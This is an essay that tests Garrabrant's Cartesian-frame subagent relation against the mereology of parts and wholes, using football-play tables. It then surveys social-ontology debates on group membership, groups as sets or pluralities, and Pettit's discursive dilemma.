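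People sometimes doubt that parthood is transitive. A player's fingers are part of the player, and the player is part of the team, but it sounds wrong to say that the fingers are part of the team. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we are hearing "part" in a restricted sense, such as "direct part", which need not be transitive even if parthood in general is. But the restricted kinds of subagent relation, additive (which represents commitment) and multiplicative (which represents membership), are each transitive, as Garrabrant and colleagues note. For example, if a unit of blockers is a multiplicative subagent of the team, so is every blocker in the unit.

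### Alice, Bob and the dessert

Antisymmetry fails. Garrabrant's example is a pair of people who have to settle on a dessert, with Alice as the leader. She can choose cake, choose pie, or let Bob decide. The worlds record only which dessert it is:

| Alice | Bob would choose cake | Bob would choose pie |
|---|---|---|
| **choose cake** | cake | cake |
| **choose pie** | pie | pie |
| **let Bob decide** | cake | pie |

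Nothing outside the pair affects the dessert, so the pair's table has only one column. Without duplicates, it also has only two rows:

| Alice and Bob together | only state |
|---|---|
| **cake** | cake |
| **pie** | pie |

Alice is a subagent of the pair. To show this, we need two morphisms, one for each choice Bob might make. If Bob would choose cake, the forward map sends "choose cake" and "let Bob decide" to the pair's cake option, and "choose pie" to its pie option. If Bob would choose pie, the forward map sends "let Bob decide" to the pie option instead. Each backward map sends the pair's only state to the column of Alice's table for that choice by Bob, so together the two maps reach both columns.

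The pair is also a subagent of Alice. One morphism is enough to show this. It sends the pair's cake option to "choose cake" and its pie option to "choose pie", and it sends both of Alice's columns back to the pair's only state. The worlds match because neither of these two rows depends on Bob.

So Alice and the pair are subagents of each other, but they are not equivalent, since Alice has three different rows and the pair has two. In the earlier case of the two running backs, each back and the team were also subagents of each other, but their tables were the same, so that case was not a counterexample of this kind.

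Alice is a multiplicative subagent of the pair, as a player is of a team, but the pair is also an additive subagent of Alice. If she promises never to let Bob decide, we delete the bottom row of her table. Her two columns are then duplicates, so her table reduces to the pair's.

Garrabrant compares Bob to a coin that nobody else can see. In game theory, a choice that depends on such a coin is a *mixed strategy*, and Alice's third option is like a mixture of the first two. Garrabrant conjectures, informally, that two finite frames are subagents of each other exactly when we can turn one into the other by adding and removing options of this kind.

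With infinite tables, antisymmetry can fail through commitments alone. In a version of Garrabrant's example, someone thinks of a whole number, possibly zero. The agent guesses a whole number from one upwards and picks a colour, red or blue. If the guess is right, the agent wins a prize of that colour. If the number is zero, no guess can win.

Suppose the agent promises never to guess "one, red". The new agent is an additive subagent of the original, but it is a different agent because there is now a number that can win a blue prize but not a red one. If the agent then rules out "one, blue" as well, the number one can't win any prize, just like zero. The columns for zero and one are now duplicates, and merging them and renumbering the rest gives the original table. So each agent can be obtained from the other by making a commitment.

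### What mutual subagents have in common

If two agents are subagents of each other and each has at least one environment state, they can ensure the same sets of worlds. For example, Alice and the pair can each ensure cake, and each can ensure pie. But two agents that can ensure the same sets need not be subagents of each other. A passer whose receiver always runs left can ensure the same sets as the team, but the team is not his subagent, because it has two options that never yield I and he has only one.

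A defender of the analogy with parthood could reply that antisymmetry is disputed for parts too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Judith Jarvis Thomson's view that a statue and the clay that constitutes it are distinct but part of each other. It also describes the Net of Indra in Huayan Buddhism, in which every jewel has every other jewel as a part. These examples make the failure of antisymmetry for subagents less of a problem for the analogy, but they aren't close parallels. The statue and the clay occupy the same place and differ in how we classify them, whereas the pair includes a person whom Alice doesn't include.

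We could restore antisymmetry by counting mutual subagents as one agent. This is mathematically sound, because the subagent relation is reflexive and transitive. However, Alice would then be the same agent as the pair, which is a serious drawback in an account of membership.

Finer worlds work better in this case. If the worlds also record who chose the dessert, the pair can ensure that Bob chooses cake, which Alice cannot ensure alone. The pair is then no longer her subagent, but she is still a subagent of the pair.

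### What is left when a player is removed

If supplementation held for subagents, removing a player would leave another subagent that did not overlap him. The obvious candidate is the player's sister, meaning the rest of the team, which is the receiver in the passing play. Every multiplicative subagent has a sister, which is also a multiplicative subagent of the same team.

But sisters can overlap. Bob is Alice's sister in the pair, so he is what remains if we take her away from it. He is also her subagent by transitivity, since he is a subagent of the pair and the pair is a subagent of Alice. When she lets him decide, his two choices have the same results as her first two options, and when she doesn't, his choice makes no difference.

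Supplementation had to fail once antisymmetry failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that supplementation implies antisymmetry for any reflexive and transitive relation. If two different things are part of each other, every part of one is also part of the other, so neither has a part outside the other.

The passing play has the same difficulty even though the team is not a subagent of the passer. With the worlds I, T and B, the receiver's table is identical to the passer's once we swap the names of throws and runs. Up to equivalence they are the same agent, distinguished only by our labels on the tables, and taking the passer out of the team leaves another copy of him.

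The additive case is tidier, although it looks less like parthood. Suppose each world specifies the direction of the throw. The team that only throws left then has a brother, the team that only throws right. Every world in a subagent's table also appears in its superagent's table, so a subagent of both brothers would need worlds in which the ball went both left and right. Its table can therefore have no cells. Apart from such empty tables, the brothers do not overlap. But nobody would call them parts of one team, because they never play together.

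### Subagents and superagents of everything

Even the empty tables are a problem for supplementation. The frame with one option and no environment states, written ⊤, is a subagent of every agent because it has no states for the morphisms to reach. The same is true of the frame with no options and no states. Such frames can describe real situations. When the receiver's position is vacant, the passer's frame has two rows and no columns, and since empty rows are duplicates, it is equivalent to ⊤.

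Any two agents therefore have a subagent in common. If this counts as overlap, all agents overlap one another, and no team can have what supplementation requires, which is a subagent that does not overlap a given member.

Mereologists face the same choice about a *null item*, something that is part of everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that supplementation rules out a null item unless that item is the only thing that exists. Most mereologists therefore reject null items. Others treat the null item as an algebraic fiction and restrict supplementation to *genuine* parts, those that are not part of everything.

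This restriction is not enough for subagents. A spectator who has only one option, and one environment state for each world that can occur in the play, is a subagent of both the passer and the receiver. He is not a subagent of everything, because he cannot be a subagent of an agent whose table lacks some of these worlds. So the passer and the receiver still have a genuine subagent in common.

We can exclude the spectator by counting only subagents with a real choice. A subagent has a real choice if two of its options lead to different worlds in at least one environment state. Suppose the worlds record the throw, the run and the cover. In any one state, a subagent of the passer can affect only the throw, because the run and the cover are fixed. Similarly, a subagent of the receiver can affect only the run. A subagent of both could affect neither the throw nor the run, so it would have no real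 choice. On this stricter reading of "overlap", the passer and the receiver are separate, and the receiver is what remains of the team without the passer.

At the other extreme, the frame ⊥, whose agent picks the world, is a superagent of everything. As we saw with the categorical definition, every state of an agent has its own morphism to ⊥, so these morphisms cover all the agent's states. If the worlds record the throw, the run and the cover, the agent of ⊥ is the passer, receiver and defender together, since they settle everything the worlds describe.

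This frame also has smaller versions, in which an agent can pick any world in a set S and no other. Such an agent's subagents are exactly the agents whose tables contain only worlds in S, so a subagent need not contribute anything to the choice of world.

### The defender as a teammate

The defender is a harder case. We have already used an inner game to show that he meets the definition of a subagent of the opposing team when the worlds are I, T and B. Working out the morphisms shows how closely he resembles a real member. Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss this case.

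The defender chooses the cover and faces the team's four joint choices:

| defender | both left | throw left, run right | throw right, run left | both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cover left** | B | I | I | T |
| **cover right** | T | I | I | B |

The first morphism sends "cover left" to "both left" and "cover right" to "both right". Its backward map does the same: it sends the team's state "cover left" to the defender's state "both left", and "cover right" to "both right". There are four combinations to check:

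| defender's option | team's state | world in the defender's table | world in the team's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cover left** | cover left | cover left against both left: B | both left against cover left: B |
| **cover left** | cover right | cover left against both right: T | both left against cover right: T |
| **cover right** | cover left | cover right against both left: T | both right against cover left: T |
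| **cover right** | cover right | cover right against both right: B | both right against cover right: B |

The worlds agree in every case, so this is a morphism, and it reaches the states "both left" and "both right". Two constant morphisms reach the two mismatched states. One sends both of the defender's options to "throw left, run right" and both of the team's states back to "throw left, run right", so each side of the equation is I. The other does the same with "throw right, run left". The three morphisms reach all four of the defender's states, so he is a subagent of the team.

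The defender is also a multiplicative subagent of the team, the kind meant to represent team members. The extra condition is that the team must be a subagent of the defender after we swap the rows and columns of both tables. The swap turns each table into the other, so this is the same condition we have just checked.

Since the relation is multiplicative, the defender has a sister in the opposing team. We can find one from the inner game. Her two options are to make the throw and the run match and to make them differ:

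| sister | defender stops the pass | defender is fooled |
|---|---|---|
| **match** | B | T |
| **differ** | I | I |

If the defender picks a side and his sister picks "match", the pair produces "both left" or "both right". If she picks "differ", the pair produces a mismatch. These are all the team's options up to equivalence, so the formal theory lets us divide the team into its opponent and an imaginary partner who decides whether the throw and the run match. The table with worlds I, T and B gives no reason to prefer the division into passer and receiver over this one.

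As we saw earlier, the defender stops being a subagent of the team if each world records the throw, the run and the cover.

### Why coarser worlds produce more subagents

The defender illustrates a general rule. Suppose we replace a detailed set of worlds W with a coarser set V, using a function p that maps each world in W to its less detailed description in V. For the passing play, p maps a record such as "throw left, run left, cover right" to T. Garrabrant and colleagues define the coarse version of a frame by applying p to every cell of the table and keeping the same options and environment states. They note that a morphism between the detailed frames is still a morphism between the coarse ones.

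We can use this to prove that coarsening preserves subagents. Let C be a subagent of D over W. For each state e of C, there is a morphism (g, h) from C to D and a state f of D with h(f) = e. The morphism satisfies

a · h(f′) = g(a) ⋆ f′

for every option a of C and state f′ of D. Applying p to both sides gives

p(a · h(f′)) = p(g(a) ⋆ f′),

which is the equation for a morphism between the coarse frames. The maps g and h have not changed, so h(f) is still e. Since this works for every e, the coarse version of C is a subagent of the coarse version of D.

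The converse is false, because p can map two different worlds to the same world. The second equation can then hold when the first does not, which is how the defender becomes a subagent of the team.

An example of coarsening from Garrabrant and colleagues shows the same effect without a contest. In it, an eater enjoys an apple and an orange equally, at level 2, and chocolate more, at level 3. Suppose one person can choose between an apple and chocolate, and another between an orange and chocolate. If the worlds record the snack, neither person is a subagent of the other, since only the first can ensure an apple and only the second can ensure an orange. If the worlds record only the level of enjoyment, the two tables are identical and each person is a subagent of the other. In the extreme case, with only one world, any two agents are equivalent if each has at least one option and at least one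 environment state.

A modeller can rely more on a negative result than on a positive one. If one agent is not a subagent of another when the worlds are coarse, describing the same options and states in more detail cannot make it one. For example, the team is not a subagent of the passer with the worlds I, T and B, so it is not one with any finer worlds. But an agent that is a subagent with coarse worlds may not be one with finer worlds.

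The relation is most like "part of" when the worlds record every player's choice. Suppose there is a fixed list of players, each with at least two options, who choose independently. Then one coalition is a subagent of another exactly when all its members belong to the other. We already know that a coalition is a subagent of any coalition that contains it. If some player belongs to the first coalition but not the second, the argument that excluded the defender applies to him. His choice is part of a on one side of the equation for morphisms and part of f on the other, so the two sides cannot always give the same world.

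Antisymmetry holds among such coalitions because two coalitions with the same members are the same coalition. If one coalition is part of a larger one, the remaining players form a coalition that shares no members with the first. These are the rules of parthood that failed for Alice and for the passer.

However, this success depends on the modeller having already decided, in describing the worlds, who the players were and which choices belonged to whom. Even with the finest worlds, the passer is a subagent both of his coalition with the receiver, which is a team, and of his coalition with the defender, which isn't. The relation compares what agents can do about the results that the worlds describe, and does not identify who belongs to whom.

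### Is the abstraction a fault?

Garrabrant could answer that his theory was not meant to identify teams. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, he presents it as an attempt to understand what agents' options are, and he calls a frame "a particular way of conceptually carving up the world". He expects modellers to use coarse worlds, because a description that includes every subatomic particle is rarely useful. He also deliberately treats agent and environment symmetrically, so any table's rows and columns can be swapped. Together, these choices produce the defender's case, because his table is the team's with rows and columns swapped, and I, T and B leave out the facts that would distinguish the two sides.

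In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant hoped to separate the features of agency that stay the same under different descriptions from those that depend on how we divide up the world. He found that observation depends on the description. An agent, in his account, observes a fact if it can make its choices depend on that fact. In his example, an AI has to say whether a number is prime, and its internal work may make it hot. If the worlds leave out the heat, the AI can observe whether the number is prime. If they include the heat, it cannot, because no option exactly combines the behaviour of two simpler options, heat included. The coarsening result shows that whether one agent is a subagent of another depends on the description in a similar way, and also shows in which direction the answer can change.

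This is a good defence of the relation as a way to compare powers. If the defender is a subagent of the team, someone who cares only about I, T and B can correctly conclude that the team can ensure anything about the result that he can. The defence is weaker for Garrabrant's further claim that the definition captures the relationship between a component and a whole. The defender plays for the other side whether or not anybody records which way he went, so a definition of membership should exclude him under either description.

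## Are people literally parts of the groups they belong to?

A definition of membership that excludes the defender under any description needs facts about the team that are not in the tables. One proposal is that the passer and the receiver are literally parts of the team, as a wheel is part of a car, and that the defender is not. The proposal comes from social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what groups, offices and institutions are. It was popular in the 1970s, until David-Hillel Ruben argued in *Social wholes and parts* (1983) that people are not parts of social entities. It then almost disappeared from the literature for two decades. Katherine Hawley's *Social Mereology* (2018) answers Ruben's objections and defends the proposal.

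### Why members might be parts

We can't tell from everyday language whether people are literally parts of their groups. Hawley points out that we can call the same person a member of a management team, part of it, or one of it. We also use "member" for people who don't together form anything larger. A gym's members, for example, are usually just customers with a contract, like a train company's season-ticket holders.

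Hawley argues instead from what groups are like. A book group can fit into a kitchen and make enough noise to wake the baby, and the same group can be a source of prestige in the village. If the group is a material thing made up of people, it is easy to see how it can have both physical and social features, and why so much about it depends on its members, since wholes generally depend on their parts. Hawley does not think this proves her view, but she thinks we should accept the view unless the objections to it succeed.

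Some objections apply only to a strict theory of parts, on which a whole can never gain or lose a part. On that theory, a team that signed a new player would become a different team. Hawley replies that organisms replace their cells all the time, and we still count cells as parts of organisms. She therefore defends parthood in the ordinary sense, in which wholes can change their parts.

Other philosophers give more weight to how a group is organised. Katherine Ritchie, whose account Hawley discusses, holds that a group is the realization of a structure. A football team's structure has places for a passer and receivers, and specifies how they relate to each other. The passer throws to the receivers, who try to catch the ball. The team exists when people fill these places and stand in these relations. Strohmaier (2019), in *Group Membership and Parthood*, counts Ritchie's account as a version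 of the parthood view because it treats members as parts of a whole partly defined by its structure.

### The hand and the team

Ruben's most influential objection relies on the transitivity of parthood, one of the formal rules for parts. Applied to the receiver, it has four premises:

1. The receiver's hand is part of the receiver.
2. If the members of a team are parts of it, the receiver is part of the team.
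3. Any part of a part of a thing is part of that thing.
4. The receiver's hand is not part of the team.

If members are parts, the first three premises imply that the hand is part of the team. The hand isn't part of the team, so members are not parts. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks members are parts has to reject a premise, and few philosophers want to reject transitivity.

Hawley rejects the last premise. She considers Gabriel Uzquiano's version of the argument, in which he takes it to be obvious that Justice Breyer's arm was not part of the US Supreme Court. She asks how many arms *are* parts of the Court, and suggests that "eighteen" is a more plausible answer than "none". This is weak evidence, as she acknowledges, because somebody who answers "eighteen" may only be counting the nine justices' arms. But the claim that the arm is not a part also rests on how the words sound,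 so intuition does not strongly favour either side.

A stronger version of the objection is that if a justice and his arm are both simply parts of the Court, the parthood view seems to miss the fact that only the justice can vote. Hawley replies that a general theory of what groups are doesn't have to explain this difference. A dog's heart and a single molecule in the heart are both parts of the dog, although only the heart is an organ. A physiologist can explain what makes something an organ, and nobody takes the explanation to show that organs are not parts. Similarly, a constitutional lawyer can explain what makes someone a justice.

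The premises may also use "part" in more than one sense. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, distinguish six relations that English speakers express with "part of" and similar phrases:

| relation | example |
|---|---|
| **component and integral object** | pedal and bike |
| **member and collection** | ship and fleet |
| **portion and mass** | slice and pie |
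| **stuff and object** | steel and car |
| **feature and activity** | paying and shopping |
| **place and area** | Everglades and Florida |

Winston and colleagues conclude that transitivity appears to fail when a speaker switches from one kind of part-whole relation to another. The hand seems to belong to the receiver as a pedal belongs to a bike, while the receiver belongs to the team as a ship belongs to a fleet. If so, the first two premises are true in different senses, and we can't combine them to conclude anything about the hand and the team.

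This reply works less well for a team with fixed positions, which resembles a bike as well as a fleet because its players have different jobs that fit together. If we think of the receiver as a component of an organised whole, both steps use the same relation, and we are back to asking whether the hand is part of the team. The taxonomy is also a theory of how people use words, so it can explain why the conclusion sounds wrong, but the conclusion could still be true of parthood in the broad sense Hawley has in mind.

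### The player and the league

Membership and parthood are different relations, because parthood is transitive and membership is not. A player is a member of a club, and the club is a member of a league, but the player is not a member of the league. A change of meaning cannot explain this, since "member" has the same meaning in both steps.

Members can be parts of a group even though parthood is transitive and membership is not. Every parent is an ancestor, and an ancestor of an ancestor is an ancestor, but a parent of a parent is not a parent. In the same way, every member of a group can be one of its parts even if not every part is a member. A player on a team would then be part of the team's league without being a member of it, which is also how people talk.

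Hawley gives the example of the Institute of Philosophy in London, which accepts both individual philosophers and whole university departments as members. Under the Institute's rules, belonging to a member department does not make someone a member of the Institute, but the rules could have been written so that it did. Informal groups may have no such rule. Hawley imagines twins who take turns attending a book group, share one copy of the book and pay a single share of the host's birthday present. The group could decide to count them as two members or as one.

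### What makes a part a member

Strohmaier thinks Hawley leaves too much to the rules of each group. A theory of organisms that never said what an organ is would be incomplete, and he thinks the same of a theory of groups that doesn't say what a member is. He considers three conditions that a part might have to meet, and finds a counterexample to each when it is used alone:

| condition | counterexample |
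|---|---|
| **someone has designated it as a member** | Congress could designate stones as members of the Supreme Court, but they would not be members |
| **it is an agent** | a union member is part of a congress of union branches, but only the branches are members of the congress |
| **it has a function in the group** | a hand that holds the door open for a reading group has a function, but is not a member |

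His solution combines them by defining a group's members as exactly those of its parts that are agents and whose appropriate designation is to help the group function. The last phrase also keeps the definition from being circular. If it referred to parts designated *as members*, we would need to know what a member is to understand the definition.

This definition gives the right answers in several cases that the subagent relation could not settle. The spectator who cheers is not a member, because nobody has designated him to contribute to the team's play. Nor is the defender, whose job is to contribute to the other team. The receiver who takes a bribe to lose is still a member, because he still has his position. A machine that throws the ball in place of the passer may be part of the team, but it is a member only if it is an agent.

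However, the definition relies on two things it does not explain. It applies only to parts of the group, so we already need to know what the parts are. It also requires every member to be an agent, so a club can be a member of a league only if the club itself is an agent. Strohmaier argues for this requirement fairly briefly. He assumes that a court could not have stones as members whatever the law said, but someone who thinks the law determines who the members are would not accept this assumption.

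### The court and the committee

The remaining objections are based on things that are true of a group but not of the people in it. They use Leibniz's law, the principle that if x and y are the same thing, whatever is true of x is true of y. Ruben, for example, argued that the Red Cross may be located at its headquarters at night, when nobody is there, and is not located in its employees' homes when they are asleep. So it seems that the Red Cross cannot be a whole made up of people.

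Hawley answers that a person can also have an official location. A woman can vote by post in a district where she is not present, and she may owe tax in two places at once. We still take the taxpayer and the woman to be the same person, who has a physical location and also stands in legal relations to other places. We can say the same of the Red Cross.

Uzquiano's puzzle about the Supreme Court works in a similar way. The Court cannot be a particular set of people that includes Justice Breyer, because it decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, long before he joined. This problem goes away if "the Supreme Court" refers, at any time, to whoever the justices are then, but that would not distinguish the Court from a Special Committee on Judicial Ethics if the same nine justices made up both. The Court can interpret the Constitution and the Committee cannot, and the two may meet on different days, so by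 Leibniz's law they are different groups. Uzquiano concludes that a group is a further kind of thing, constituted at a time by a set of people but not identical to that set.

López de Sa (2007), in *The Chief Supreme Court Justice*, replies that the same puzzle arises for one person. Suppose that the Chief Justice is also the head of the Special Committee. The two offices have different powers and involve chairing different meetings, but one person holds both. Hawley makes the same point with Boris Johnson, who for a time was both Mayor of London and a Member of Parliament. If a difference in powers showed that the Court and the Committee were two things, it would also show that the Mayor and the MP were two things, in the same place and with the same height and weight.

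We then need another way to understand "The Committee does not meet on Mondays" when the same people do meet on Mondays, as the Court. Hawley offers two. The sentence may mean that they do not meet *as the Committee*, just as someone can give one piece of advice as a colleague and another as a friend. Or it may be strictly false, and sound true only because saying that the Committee meets on Mondays would suggest that it does its business then. Richardson (2022) adds that two clubs with the same members seem different because we perceive conflicting social norms as governing them.

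The comparison with a single person is a good reply to Uzquiano because it shows that two sets of powers need not belong to two things. But Hawley's view also requires that the Court and the Committee are one thing, and the comparison doesn't show that. A philosopher who already thinks that a statue differs from its clay can say that the Court differs from the people on it in the same way. Hawley accepts that such philosophers can still treat members as parts. They only have to allow that two wholes can have all the same parts.

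### Groups as sets and groups as many

The main rivals to the parthood view identify a group with something else. Nikk Effingham proposes that a group is a set, which Hawley summarises as a set of ordered pairs involving possible worlds, times and people. The set is like a register that lists who belongs to the group at each time, for each way history might go. Suppose that Ann and Ben make up a club in 2025, and Ann and Carl make it up in 2026. Both entries belong to the same register, so the club can change its members even though a set cannot. Two clubs with the same actual members are also different sets if somebody could have joined one without joining the other.

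Horden and López de Sa (2020), in *Groups as Pluralities*, object that treating groups as sets makes it hard to explain how groups have locations and cause things to happen. On their view, a team is its players, taken together, rather than a single thing. They treat "the Supreme Court" as a disguised plural, which looks singular but refers to several people. The word "scissors" is the reverse case, since it looks plural but refers to one tool. A player is then one of the people who are the team, rather than a part of it or an element of a set.

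According to Pagano (2023), the vast majority of philosophers hold that a group is fundamentally one thing, not just the people who are its members. They generally argue that a group can have different members at different times, but its current members cannot become different people, so the group is not those people. Horden and López de Sa reply that "the Supreme Court" refers to different people at different times, as "the Chief Justice" does. The sentence "The Chief Justice used to be someone else" is true, even though John Roberts, who was Chief Justice when they wrote, was never anyone else.

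They also have to explain how the same court could have decided cases in 1857 and in 1973, even though no justice served in both years. They answer that "the same" can mean "of the same type", as when we point at two apples and say that this is the same fruit as that. Wilhelm (2022), in *Pluralities, counterparts, and groups*, instead identifies a group with some people at a single time. He explains statements about its past and its possible future through counterparts, which are other collections of people suitably related to the present one.

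The four views describe the relation between player and team differently:

| view | the team is | the player is | two clubs with the same members are |
|---|---|---|---|
| **parthood** | a material whole made up of players | a part of it | one whole in two roles, or two wholes with the same parts |
| **structure** | an organisation with people in its places | someone who fills a place | two groups, if they have different structures |
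| **set** | a register of actual and possible members | someone on the register | two sets, if their members could differ |
| **plural** | the players | one of them | the same people under two names |

These views are closer together than the table may suggest. Hawley says all sides agree that the people exist and that sets of them exist. They disagree about which of these things is the group. Uzquiano, in *Groups*, has since developed a view that shares something with both the structural and the plural accounts. On this view, a group at a given time is nothing over and above its members as they meet some complex condition. For a queue, the condition is a spatial arrangement, while a football team would need a more demanding one.

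### Substitutes and new players

A substitute who spends the whole game on the bench is a member of the team by Strohmaier's definition, because the club has designated him to contribute if the coach needs him. Hawley thinks there are many overlapping groups with slightly different boundaries, and that our interests and conventions determine which of them we are talking about. For example, "the team" can refer to the squad, which includes the substitute, or to only the eleven players on the field.

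On any one play, the substitute, like the spectator, formally counts as a subagent of the team but contributes nothing to its choice. Unlike the spectator, though, the substitute belongs to the squad.

On Hawley's view, a team that gradually replaces all its players is no more puzzling than an animal that replaces its cells. She favours four-dimensionalism, the theory that things have parts at different times as well as in different places. The team's earlier parts then include the old players, and its later parts include the new ones. On the plural view, the people who are the team now are not the people who were the team before, and it is the same team only in the sense in which two apples are the same fruit.

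The plural view has difficulty with the sentence "The team that won on Saturday is a hundred years old." The players won, but none of them is a hundred. Horden and López de Sa could say that the age belongs to the abstract role of being that team. But they also say that roles do not fight, sing or vote, and presumably roles do not win football matches either. So they would need "the team" to refer to two things in one sentence. Hawley's long-lived whole can both have won on Saturday and be a hundred years old.

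On a structural view, the team survives if the new players fill the old places. The view runs into difficulty if it requires every place to be filled, because a team that lost its only kicker would then stop existing until it found another. Lasagni (2024), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, points out that a structure can also make particular members necessary. For example, a duo whose agreement names its two singers could not survive the replacement of both, even if the new pair sang the same songs equally well.

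The team's table would not change if each new player had the same options as the one he replaced. So we can't tell from the table whether this is the old team with new players or a new team.

### Parts that are not agents, and agents that are not parts

Even if members are parts of a team, that alone doesn't make them agents. The receiver's hand is part of the receiver, and by transitivity part of the team, but it doesn't decide to close around the ball. We could still write a table for it, with "close" and "stay open" as its rows and the rest of the receiver in its environment. With suitable options for the team, the hand would then meet the formal definition of a subagent. But we could write a table for the atmosphere too, so being able to write one for the hand is not a reason to call it an agent.

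A person can also be part of a team without being its subagent, even in the formal sense. Suppose the receiver also belongs to a chess team, and the worlds record both the football play and his first move in tomorrow's chess match. He can ensure that he opens with the king's pawn, but the football team cannot, because his chess moves are not among its options. By the earlier rule that a team can ensure whatever its subagents can, the receiver, with all his options, is not a subagent of the football team.

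His choice of where to run, considered separately, gives us a subagent of the football team, and his choice of chess move gives us a subagent of the chess team. On the parthood view, the whole man is part of both teams, so the teams overlap. The subagent relation instead divides him by his choices. So Garrabrant can treat a player as a subagent of the team even though the player has a life outside football, because the table includes only what the player can do in the game.

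In one of Strohmaier's examples, a reading group and a chess club have the same members, but only the reading group may book rooms in the department. On Hawley's view the two clubs are one material thing. But these people have an option as the reading group that they lack as the chess club, so we need two tables. The passer and the receiver were the opposite case, since they are two men but had the same table when the worlds were only I, T and B. So we cannot infer the number of groups from the number of tables, or the reverse.

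Finally, someone who is not part of a group can make part of its choice. Suppose that a club hires an outside consultant to call its plays by radio. He calls left or right, and the players either both go to the side he calls or throw the ball away, which counts as incomplete:

| consultant | players follow the call, cover left | players follow the call, cover right | players throw the ball away |
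|---|---|---|---|
| **call left** | B | T | I |
| **call right** | T | B | I |

If the club's options are all the combinations of a call by the consultant and a response by the players, the consultant is a multiplicative subagent of the club, as the passer is of the team. But he works for a fee, is not in the squad and may call plays for another club next week. Hawley's example of gym members shows that a contract with an organisation does not make someone part of it.

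The consultant meets Strohmaier's two conditions, since he is an agent and the club has designated him to contribute to its functioning. He fails to be a member only if he is not a part of the club, and theories of groups differ on whether he is. On a structural view, he may well be a part, because the club's organisation has a place for someone who calls plays and he fills it. On Hawley's view, one whole includes him and a smaller one doesn't, and convention determines which we call the club.

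The modeller instead has to decide whether the consultant's call belongs to the club. If the modeller assigns the call to the club's environment, and the worlds record what the consultant calls, then the consultant can ensure a call to the left but the club cannot, so he is no longer its subagent. The choice between the two models depends on whether the club acts through him when he calls a play, and we can't determine that from his contract or from whether he is part of the club.

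## When the members and the group are both agents

Whether a club acts through its consultant matters only if the club acts at all. We can't settle that by writing a table, because we can write one for any set of players. Here is the table for the passer and the defender, who want opposite results:

| passer and defender | receiver runs left | receiver runs right |
|---|---|---|
| **throw left, cover left** | B | I |
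| **throw left, cover right** | T | I |
| **throw right, cover left** | I | T |
| **throw right, cover right** | I | B |

This table is as well formed as the team's, and each of the two men is a subagent of the pair, but nobody would call the pair an agent on that basis. We need a further test to tell a composite agent from an arbitrary selection of agents. Philosophers have mostly looked at how a group forms its judgements, while AI safety researchers, who have recently taken up the problem, look at its choices and goals.

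### Three judges

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that some groups are agents with attitudes of their own. On their account, an agent represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts on its representations to achieve those goals, which even a simple robot can do. In *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, Pettit also begins with a similar imaginary device. He counts corporations and other corporate bodies, but not unincorporated groups, as agents in a straightforward sense.

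Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that a corporation's attitudes are more than the sum of its members' attitudes, using a problem he calls the *discursive dilemma*. In an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

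| | valid contract? | breach? | liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **judge A** | yes | no | no |
| **judge B** | no | yes | no |
| **judge C** | yes | yes | yes |
| **majority** | yes | yes | no |

The majority's judgments are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. Judges A and C accept the contract, judges B and C accept the breach, and only judge C accepts both. If the judges vote on liability, the defendant wins by two votes to one. If they vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results, he loses.

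The gap between a group and its members can be wider than this. Pettit imagines three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the equipment is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a two-to-one majority, so if the company votes on the premises, it makes a sacrifice that every member opposes.

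A group can also restore consistency by keeping the majority's conclusion and overturning one of the premises. Either way, it has to depart from the majority on something. Pettit describes this as a choice between being responsive to individual members and being rational as a group, since a group can't be sure of having both. List and Pettit have proved a general theorem about this. Suppose a procedure treats all members equally and settles every proposition by the same rule, based only on the members' votes on that proposition. When the propositions are connected as they are in the court case, no such procedure gives complete and consistent judgements for every possible set of votes.

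Most groups don't vote on reasons as courts do, but they can still face the dilemma through decisions made at different times. Suppose a football club's board votes in March to spend no more than it earns, and in May it accepts a forecast of its earnings. In August a majority wants to sign a receiver the club can't afford on that forecast. The board must then either contradict its earlier decisions or overrule its current majority.

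Pettit argues that groups with purposes are bound to resolve such conflicts in favour of consistency, and he calls doing so *collectivizing reason*. He thinks groups that do this are intentional subjects, and even institutional persons, though he doesn't think they have a collective consciousness.

By this test, a club with a board and a record of decisions may well be an agent. A passer and a receiver who improvise after a play breaks down are not one, because they have no way of forming judgements together. A club whose coach decides everything is a less obvious case. Its judgements may be consistent, but they are the coach's, so the dilemma gives us no reason to attribute them to anyone else.

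### Does the court have a mind of its own?

Critics object that Pettit's account leaves out what the members are trying to achieve. Suppose the court votes on the premises, and judge A wants the defendant to win. She can vote that the contract was invalid even though she believes it was valid. The court then finds by two votes to one that there was no valid contract, although two of its three judges think there was, and the defendant is not liable. We can't explain the court's finding without mentioning judge A's tactics, so these critics conclude that we should explain what groups do in terms of their members.

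This is a good objection to treating the court as a self-contained reasoner, but a weaker one to the claim that the court has a view at all, because the official finding may bind the judges in later cases regardless of how they reached it.

Other critics accept that groups have attitudes but deny that those attitudes are rational. If a group's attitudes are whatever a rule such as majority voting produces, then the court believes that there was a contract and that the defendant breached it, but denies that the defendant is liable. Pettit's groups avoid this result only because they set the rule aside when it leads to a contradiction.

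*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports a first empirical test of the argument. A court's decision may state a premise that only a minority of its judges support. If such premises have as much precedential force as reasons that a majority supports, this suggests that the court has a mind of its own. If the majority's reasons have more force, we can explain the court's attitudes by those of its judges. The test found no discontinuity between the court's attitudes and those of its judges. This evidence is about courts and precedent, so it doesn't rule out a different result for companies.

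*Do corporations have minds of their own?* (Ludwig 2017) gives a deflationary account of what we say about corporations. Corporations seem to have goals and beliefs that outlast the people who work for them. Ludwig explains this through *status roles*, which are positions whose function depends on people's collective acceptance. A banknote's function also depends on acceptance, but someone in a status role performs its function partly by acting intentionally in that role.

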